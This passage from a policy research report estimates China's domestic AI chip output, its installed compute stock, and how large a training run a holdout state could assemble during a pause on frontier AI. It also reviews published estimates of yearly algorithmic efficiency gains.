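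Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, also treated HBM as the bottleneck. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is close to Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips, although the chips differ. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM.

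Patel and colleagues predicted that China's total would fall in 2026, but Epoch expects it to nearly double. Most of the difference comes from Huawei's 950PR. Patel and colleagues left LPDDR memory out of their forecast because they considered it unsuitable for training leading models with reinforcement learning or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei then planned 750,000 950PR chips, which probably use a similar kind of memory.

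In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, took a simpler approach. He started from published estimates for 2025 and assumed that production would grow quickly.

| Huawei AI chips made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
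| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM | – |

McGuire's two cases for 2027 come to about 1 million and 2 million H100e at Epoch's chip speeds. They give a useful range but are weak forecasts, because he doesn't derive them from the supply of memory or wafers. He was also arguing against selling American chips to China, and he meant the high case to show that his conclusion would hold even with a generous estimate of Huawei's output. Yet his high case for 2025 almost exactly matches the figure SemiAnalysis had published three months earlier, and Epoch's later estimate is the same.

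The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips for 2025, a figure McGuire also cites. Patel and colleagues think this is far too low. They count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC in breach of export controls. Those dies let Huawei make many more chips than it could have with SMIC's supply alone. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026.

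### How many advanced wafers China can process

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips (the 7-nanometre class and better) at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call this estimate conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing unnamed sources, reported a much lower starting point for China's output of relatively advanced chips, at under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years (Reuters, *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*, 2026). China also wants to add 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030.

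Part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with output. Capacity is what the installed machines could process, and a new factory can take a long time to reach it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with about three at TSMC. When capacity is growing quickly, each month's output comes from the smaller number of wafers started months earlier.

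Analysts may also be counting different kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nanometres and below, including chips much less advanced than an Ascend. The figure of 45,000 falls within that range, even though Patel and colleagues apply it only to the most advanced chips. Factories can use some of the same DUV machines for older and newer chips, so their advanced capacity depends on how they divide the machines' time. Which companies analysts include doesn't explain the gap, because Nikkei's lower figure is for several chipmakers and the higher one is for SMIC alone.

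The lower figure would still be enough for 2026. With the yields in the earlier table, Epoch's 1.5 million Ascend units would take nearly 11,000 wafers a month, or fewer if any TSMC dies remained. But other companies need the same wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage at SMIC as an immediate constraint. If SMIC has 45,000 wafers a month, memory is clearly the tighter limit, but if the country has fewer than 20,000, phone chips and rival AI chips may already be taking wafers that Huawei needs.

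The targets for later years are uncertain because they come from anonymous sources and describe what Chinese chipmakers hope to build. Epoch's 2030 scenario would require only about the first target, 100,000 wafers a month, with almost all of those wafers going to Huawei unless yields improved.

### What could raise output

The quickest way to make more chips would be to use more LPDDR, which CXMT already makes in volume, but it is slower. The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes of data a second between its memory and its logic dies, compared with 4 for the 950DT. It works well when a model is reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. In other work, its logic dies spend more time waiting for data. An H100e count doesn't include this difference, so a million H100e of such chips would be less useful for training than a million H100e with HBM. Epoch sees no sign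 in Huawei's roadmap to 2029 that the company plans to rely on slower memory, although a severe shortage could change that.

Smuggled HBM would be a better substitute if China could get enough. In an extreme scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, and its output rises to about 11 million H100e. That memory would cost over $40 billion even at a very low price, and Epoch calls the quantity implausible. Reuters reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Since the leading producers are South Korean and American, a coalition including both countries could search for diverted shipments at the source.

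Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, its name for stacking two layers of logic. This fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens the paths signals travel. *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, an article in the state-run Global Times, repeats Huawei's claim that its first phone chip with LogicFolding has 53.5% more transistors in a given area. The first AI chip to use the technique, the Ascend 990, is not due until 2030.

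LogicFolding does little to save wafers, because the second layer has to come from a wafer too. It could raise output when memory or package space is the limit, by putting more arithmetic beside each stack of HBM, but this would increase the demand on SMIC. Faulty dies would also spoil many stacks. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone chips would have two good dies, compared with about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing the dies before bonding them, which existing machines can do, would avoid much of this loss. A stack is also harder to cool than a single die, and a large AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip.

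A Chinese EUV machine would make much of the multipatterning unnecessary. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype. CNAS notes that the machine is not expected to be commercially viable before 2030 and that Beijing has exaggerated similar breakthroughs. Even a working machine would take years to produce in quantity and fit into a factory's process, so it is unlikely to add much to output before 2032.

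### What could reduce it

China's DUV factories depend on the countries that a coalition would need as members. ASML, a Dutch company, makes most of their immersion machines, and an expert cited by CNAS says ASML has to service them about every six months. Some of the machines could last 30 years with this servicing, but CNAS thinks that without it the machines would deteriorate significantly within a year.

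That would make cutting off servicing one of the coalition's strongest options, but there is little evidence of how fast it would work. CNAS wants governments to cut off maintenance, but its timetable seems to rest on expert judgement, since nobody has tested such a cutoff on a fleet of this size. Chinese engineers could take parts from some machines to keep others running, prioritize AI chips, and accept slower production. The Chinese company Yuliangsheng has built an immersion DUV machine, which SMIC is testing. However, the Chinese engineers best able to repair old machines are also developing the new ones.

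Stockpiles would also soften the effect of a ban on new equipment sales. CNAS reports that SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading allied suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools and that Huawei is building its own factories. They also note that ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which export rules still allowed into China, can make 7-nanometre-class chips. A ban would therefore limit China's expansion first and reduce its existing output later.

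HBM production has similar weak points. Making a stack requires etching tiny vertical channels through each memory die and bonding the dies together. CXMT can buy the best equipment for making these channels from Japanese suppliers. If Japan stopped selling it before CXMT finished expanding, memory could remain the limit on chip output into the 2030s.

A coalition could also put pressure on SMIC's capacity indirectly, by stopping TSMC from making chips for Chinese companies. TSMC makes processors for Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei gets some network and data-centre chips there through shell companies. Without TSMC, China would have to make these chips at home or go without. A government that put AI first could choose to go without, so the cutoff would hurt consumers more than it hurt the training programme.

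### Three output paths

The paths below are for the whole of China, since a government determined to catch up could use chips from every domestic company. Epoch estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, so Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 implies about 1.1 million nationally. A dagger marks each figure that this report has adjusted, interpolated or extrapolated. Unmarked figures are published estimates for Huawei, converted to H100e where necessary.

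| Output in the year (million H100e) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1† | 1.1† | 1.1† |
| 2027 | 0.35† | 1.2† | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 2.0† | 4.2† |
| 2029 | 1.25† | 3.5† | 8.7† |
| 2030 | 1.6† | 6.0† | 18 |
| 2031 | 2.0† | 9.0† | 27† |
| 2032 | 2.4† | 13.5† | 40† |

The low path follows Epoch's estimate for Huawei with Chinese HBM alone. Output falls sharply in 2027 because the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone and the path excludes chips with slower memory. After 2028 it grows by 25% a year, which assumes China can keep most of its machines running but can't buy many new ones. The path also excludes chips from Huawei's rivals, as a rough allowance for CXMT's poor yields. Output could be lower still if servicing were completely and effectively cut off.

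On the middle path, Huawei also makes chips with slower memory, totaling about 600,000 H100e a year in 2027 and 2028, and other companies still make a fifth of the national total. As a rough check, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expects China to have access to 8.8 million H100e in 2027, about 65% of it from US-designed chips, according to ServerNews' Russian-language report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That leaves 3.1 million from other chips. China probably made about 1.8 million of that in 2025 and 2026, which leaves at most 1.3 million for 2027.

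The middle path's figure for 2030 is based on Epoch's view that CXMT could reasonably expand its HBM capacity tenfold from the end of 2026. Scaling the optimistic scenario down from 18-fold to tenfold growth gives 7 to 10 million H100e, and the path uses 6 million to allow for chip design delays and low yields. After 2030, output on this path grows 50% a year.

The high path begins with McGuire's high case for 2027 and reaches the top of Epoch's scenario for 2030. It grows by a constant percentage each year between those points and by 50% a year afterwards. This path requires China to greatly expand memory production, meet at least its first target for advanced wafers, and keep getting or making tools during the pause. None of the paths includes a Chinese EUV machine working at scale.

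## Turning a stock of chips into one training run

A developer can train on any working chip it has, including chips from earlier years. The analyst therefore has to turn yearly output into a stock before working out how large a training run it allows. The stock follows from simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = (1 − r) × stock a year earlier + output during the year

Here r is the share of older chips that permanently fail or are retired each year. There is little public evidence on it. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper about recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired anything, 21% to 46% of the hardware would be lost in a year at those rates. Most faulty machines can presumably be returned to service, so 10% is a more reasonable guess. A holdout short of chips would also keep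 using old ones that a richer company would replace.

### What China already holds

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk is a newsletter on China and technology, and its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, arrives at about 2.8 million H100e:

| Source of the chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
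| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal imports are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies. Almost half of the computing power in these imports is in H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The H20 has little arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it is much better for running models than for training them. Zakaria doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

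Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher estimate for smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of all the computing power in China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates of the same flow. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Epoch allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales up on the guess that about a quarter of diversion is detected. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and gives 700,000.

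ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates agree fairly well, but they rest partly on the same evidence. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk uses that figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, while Epoch uses the paper's assumptions about sellers in its grey-market estimate. The estimates can also change with the news. When US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of chips, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

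Customs data provide some separate support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training need. In it, Nick Corvino estimates that these uses need at least 558,000 H100e of installed chips, then divides by 20%, the share of the whole stock he assumes is active at any time. His range for that share gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the match with Zakaria's count is weak confirmation. The method also seems to count some idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes an allowance for chips waiting between requests and between training runs. Dividing only the computing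 under way by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

### Which chips count

Catch-up estimates often mix up two useful starting points. The strict case assumes the state has no EUV-made chips and counts only chips from Chinese designers. The other counts every chip physically in China when the pause begins, including Nvidia chips, whether legally bought or smuggled.

Neither case should include rented chips, because they are in data centres abroad, many in Southeast Asia, and a coalition could cut off access on the first day. ChinaTalk says delays over long distances already make them unsuitable for large training runs. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article and is probably right, because the chips in a run have to exchange data quickly with each other, but the developers can be far away. Rented chips could therefore help a Chinese company finish a strong model before a pause,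 even if they were no use afterwards.

The table applies the bookkeeping formula to the strict case. It starts with ChinaTalk's 904,000 H100e at the end of 2025, adds the three output paths from the previous section and removes 10% of the older chips each year.

| Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
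| 2029 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 15 |
| 2030 | 5.0 | 13 | 32 |
| 2031 | 6.5 | 21 | 56 |
| 2032 | 8.3 | 32 | 90 |

Even if 25% of the older chips dropped out each year, the middle path would still reach about 11 million H100e in 2030, because most of the chips would be new. On the low path, the stock would be about a quarter smaller.

Even the strict case starts from a generous count of chips. ChinaTalk's count includes 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, and Huawei obtained enough dies from TSMC to make all of them. Leaving those chips out would lower the 2028 figures by about half a million H100e.

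Counting China's actual holdings adds about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, using Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. At the same loss rate, a million would remain a year later, raising the 2026 stock by half. By 2030 they would add only 5% on the middle path. Foreign chips could wear out faster than that, because Nvidia would not service smuggled ones and, according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

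Purchases just before a pause could matter more. McGuire calculates that if the United States allowed China to buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so three million of them would more than double the 2026 stock. A coalition that expected to pause would have good reason to stop such sales well in advance.

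### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is a product of four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real run achieves. Over 100 days at 30% of its 16-bit rating, one H100e performs

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Reaching the three reference targets of 5 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days therefore takes about 0.2, 2 and 20 million H100e. The strict stock at the end of 2026 is about ten times what the lowest target needs and almost exactly what the middle one needs.

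Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision can halve these figures. Most AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so at the same utilisation the targets would need only 0.1, 1 and 10 million H100e. The saving is usually smaller because the memory and network don't get any faster, so the chips sit idle more of the time, and because developers keep some steps in higher precision to avoid errors.

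Much of China's stock can't yet benefit from training in FP8, the 8-bit format used by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. The Ascend 910C doesn't support FP8 directly. In May 2026 the Ascend 950PR was the only Chinese-made AI chip that did, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's advertised speeds for the even smaller FP4 format matter mainly for running models. The 960PR, for example, should be four times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists its FP8 speed as the one for training.

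The Straits Times reports, for example, that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each is equivalent to half an H100e, so the total is 80,000 H100e. At 30% utilisation for 100 days, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit precision, or up to 4 × 10²⁶ in FP8. Both figures are below the lowest target. In 16-bit precision, the chips would take about eight months to reach that target and almost seven years to reach the middle one. DeepSeek wants these chips for running its models, so a training run would have to take capacity from its users.

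### What Ascend chips have trained

Huawei's own results give some support for assuming 30% utilisation. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% when training a large model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model was a mixture of experts, a design with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each piece of text. This reduces the arithmetic but makes the chips exchange a lot of data. Huawei's engineers used simulations to pick a model design that suited the hardware, then reduced the time spent on communication and memory.

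The largest documented training run on Chinese chips produced LongCat-2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese processors, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan doesn't name the chip, but Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, infers from the memory size that it was probably the Ascend 910B or something similar.

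Cunningham estimates the training compute with a standard rule of thumb, which is six operations for each active parameter (adjustable number) and each token (a short piece of text). LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.8 × 10¹⁰ × 3.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is a fiftieth of the lowest target and a five-hundredth of the middle one. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate for the 910B, the whole cluster equaled about 17,000 H100e, which is less than 1% of the number needed to reach the middle target in a 100-day run.

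Meituan hasn't published its utilisation. Cunningham assumes the 30% from Pangu and that the cluster made progress for 40% to 75% of the elapsed time, losing the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays. That means the chips averaged between 12% and 23% of their rated speed over the whole run. In his main case, the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan's model card for *LongCat-2.0* puts the run only at "millions of accelerator-days". Two million would imply an average of about 18%, and three million about 12%. An average of 20%, including lost time, is therefore a more cautious assumption for Chinese chips than 30%, and it raises the number of chips needed by half.

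Other evidence is mixed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. CNAS found that only two of the models in its data developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Meituan, by contrast, says it never had to return to an earlier saved version while training LongCat-2.0, although nobody outside the company can check this. LongCat-2.0 shows that a large run is possible on Chinese hardware, but it performs well below the best American models.

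Reuters reported that some of the training for DeepSeek's latest model, V4, used Huawei's Ascend chips, but neither company has said which stage, so V4 doesn't settle the matter. Cunningham thinks the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek reportedly had could have handled much of the training after the first large run. In reinforcement learning, chips spend most of their time generating answers, which is similar to serving users and suits Ascend chips fairly well. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also describes how a research group further trained all the parameters of V4 models on a Huawei system. The holdout loses less by using Chinese chips when more of a frontier model's compute goes to reinforcement learning.

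### What keeps utilisation low

A large training run puts a heavy load on the network because the chips have to share results at almost every step. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips without congestion, but the new Atlas 950 SuperPoD, designed for up to 8,192, can't guarantee full speed between distant chips because data may have to pass through several shared links. Epoch notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

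The full-size version may not exist yet. In July 2026 Huawei publicly showed a SuperPoD with 1,024 accelerator cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. Huawei says the SuperPoD is already in large-scale commercial use and expects many Chinese developers to begin training on 950DT systems in 2027. Results from those runs would be far better evidence than anything available now.

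Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows, and one broken machine can stop thousands of others. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's 54-day run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions, about eight a day, but still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 Nvidia chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

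The same failure rate would be much harder to handle at the size of the middle target. Two million H100e would be four million 950DTs, or 500,000 servers with eight chips each, and the run would be interrupted every 75 seconds. No developer could restart the whole run each time, so the software would have to drop faulty groups of chips and continue without them. New hardware is also usually less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with accelerators early in their life, describes frequent disruptions even in jobs with thousands of chips.

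Huawei's software, CANN, would also cause delays. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. The software for serving models also has gaps, which would slow reinforcement learning. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that Huawei's version of a widely used serving program had only some of the features of the Nvidia version, and that these varied from release to release. But a pause could help the holdout most with software. With no Nvidia chips to fall back on, every Chinese lab would have to find and fix problems in CANN, and Epoch thinks such a feedback loop has already begun.

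Electricity is less of a problem for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A building planned there for 950DTs would need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. At those rates, two million H100e would take 4 to 7 gigawatts, plus cooling. That is a lot, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* relays Epoch's conclusion that chips are the constraint on China's data centres.

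Gathering enough chips in one place would be harder. Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. A 100-day run at the middle target would need 24 sites the size of Horinger. A sister site at Wuhu should reach about 151,000 H100e in December 2027. The holdout would have to build a much larger site or spread one run across many sites, with slower links between them.

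### How much of the stock one run could use

No Chinese company has access to more than a small part of the national stock. Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk is that all training in China needs a pool of about 128,000 H100e, or 5% of the 2.8 million total. Corvino assumes that this pool serves five major companies, ten smaller labs, five state or military users, and developers of video, image and driving models. Together they use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so all the training in China in a year would use less compute than the lowest target. The estimate may be too low, because Corvino extrapolates from a 2024 DeepSeek model, but it suggests that the size of a single training run depends heavily on how China divides its chips.

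Many of the chips can't work together on one model. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other companies use different software, number formats and networks, and there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several brands. Smuggled Nvidia chips are more powerful, but they are spread among many small buyers. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

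The largest group of identical Chinese-designed training chips in ChinaTalk's count is the 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, worth about 500,000 H100e. If the government could put all of them into one 100-day run at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than twice the lowest target and a quarter of the middle one. Horinger already holds about 105,000 of the 910Cs.

Unlike a company, a government that treated the run as a national project could take over chips from competing firms, send all of Huawei's new output to one or two sites, and leave daily services to H20s, less common brands and chips with slow memory. It could also merge research teams so that five companies didn't each repeat the same experiments.

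Reserving chips for one training run would become harder as AI use grew. ChinaTalk estimates that serving users in China takes at least 431,000 H100e of installed chips, and that worldwide use is growing about fivefold a year. A fivefold rise in China would require more than the whole strict stock at the end of 2026. The government would then have to ration AI services, which would hurt companies and perhaps the armed forces, or accept a smaller share of chips for training.

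The final run may also account for a fifth or less of a development programme's compute, according to Cunningham. If a holdout had one cluster and needed five times the final run's compute, a programme with a 100-day final run would occupy the cluster for about 500 days.

The table shows the national chip stock, in millions of H100e, that a holdout would need under different conditions. It covers only the final training run and assumes 16-bit precision.

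| Share of stock in the run | Length | Average speed achieved | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 days | 30% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 25% | 100 days | 30% | 0.8 | 8 | 78 |
| 25% | 100 days | 20% | 1.2 | 12 | 117 |
| 25% | 300 days | 20% | 0.4 | 4 | 39 |
| 50% | 300 days | 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 5% | 300 days | 20% | 2 | 20 | 195 |

A centralised programme that used half the stock for 300 days would need the same stock as the simple calculation, despite its lower utilisation. If the share of the stock used for the run stayed at 5%, the holdout would need ten times as much. This tenfold difference between the two rows is as large as the gap between one reference target and the next, and it results from a political choice rather than a limit on manufacturing.

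### Longer runs or better chips

A holdout can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Cunningham's example is Kimi K3, a Moonshot model whose first large training run he estimates took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That run would take about 2.4 million chip-days on Ascend 950DTs, so a cluster of 81,000 chips could finish it in 30 days, 50,000 in 49 days and 27,000 in 90 days.

This exchange works well up to about a year. Beyond that, the developer is using old chips and old methods while better ones become available. A simple rule shows when it is better to wait. Suppose the computing power a developer can put into a run grows by a factor c each year, and the developer can't add chips once the run has begun. Waiting one day costs a day, but it shortens a run of T years by about T × ln(c) days. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the run would take longer than

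T = 1/ln(c) years.

If the available computing power doubles every year, the limit on a training run's length is about 17 months. On the middle path, the stock grows by roughly two-thirds in 2029, so the limit is about two years. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the limit falls to between seven and eight months, and a 300-day run would be slightly too long.

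DeepSeek's planned cluster would take almost seven years to reach the middle target. If DeepSeek could double its computing power every year, it would finish sooner by waiting a little over two years and then training for 17 months, for a total of about three years and eight months. While waiting, it could use the chips for experiments or for serving users.

The same reasoning applies to a new generation of chips. The Ascend 960DT should be twice as fast as the 950DT and go on sale about three months later. If Huawei could supply as many of them, any run that would take more than six months on 950DTs would finish sooner by waiting for the 960DT. However, the first deliveries will probably be too small for a large cluster. A developer could avoid the wait by starting on 950DTs and adding 960DTs as they arrived, but only if its software could keep chips of different speeds synchronized.

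## Lowering the target as algorithms improve

A pause would freeze the frontier's capability, but the compute needed to match it would keep falling as researchers found better model designs, training methods and data. If efficiency improves by a factor a each year, a target that takes F0 FLOP at the start of the pause will take

F0 / a^t

FLOP after t years. For the middle target, three years of progress look like this:

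| Years into the pause | a = 1 (no progress) | a = 3 | a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the middle target falls almost to the lowest one within two years. If they improve sixfold a year, it falls within three years to little more than twice the compute of LongCat-2.0, which Meituan trained on Chinese chips. A 100-day run that needed 2 million H100e at the start would then need about 9,000.

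In the catch-up formula, the holdout's growth rate *h* is the growth in the compute it can put into a run multiplied by *a*, the yearly improvement in algorithms. China's chip stock on the middle path grows about 1.6-fold a year from 2026 to 2032. Even if *a* were only 3, better algorithms would close more than twice as much of the gap each year (on a logarithmic scale) as the extra chips would. The catch-up date therefore depends heavily on *a*, for which published estimates range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

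### How researchers measure the rate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that let efficiency improve over time. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly reduction of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The study covers only pre-training, a model's first large run, and leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training.

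Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied more recent models by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They modelled each AI model's capability C as

C = k · ln(F) + b

where F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take

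e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much compute, and this is their central estimate of yearly progress.

The estimate is uncertain because it is sensitive to k, which divides the exponent and is determined by only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 models alone give fourfold progress a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold. Including statistical error widens the range to between no progress and 50-fold a year.

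MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method that doesn't need k. For a given score on Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. MIRI did this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is far above the threefold rate in its own draft treaty.

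One unusual pair of models can distort such a line. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a line through those two points would imply progress of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year. They tried a version of this method and got a median of tenfold a year, but put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. MIRI's results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The median is more stable, and stayed at 16-fold a year when MIRI removed two models that a critic had singled out.

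The same critic, in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, objects that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which can replace training compute with inference compute. In MIRI's own example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because its answers were much longer. For a holdout short of chips, this would offset part of the saving in training compute. Yet the critic still forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year on MIRI's measure, so the two sides disagree more about how to interpret the figure than about its size.

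Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He calls the evidence pretty shoddy, partly because developers publish little about the compute they use after pre-training.

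Several other sources give lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 range of roughly two- to sixfold, and according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses rates close to threefold, but it mostly pools older measurements, including the 2024 range. It also draws on *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That figure measures efficiency in running models, which may not improve at the same rate as efficiency in training them.

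### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Some estimates differ because they measure different things. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, from frontier progress, the new capability that better methods give the leaders. Catch-up can be faster because a follower knows that the goal is possible, may know which methods worked, and can often train on data that a stronger model produced.

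Catch-up progress is the relevant kind here, because the holdout only needs a cheaper way to reach a capability that already exists.

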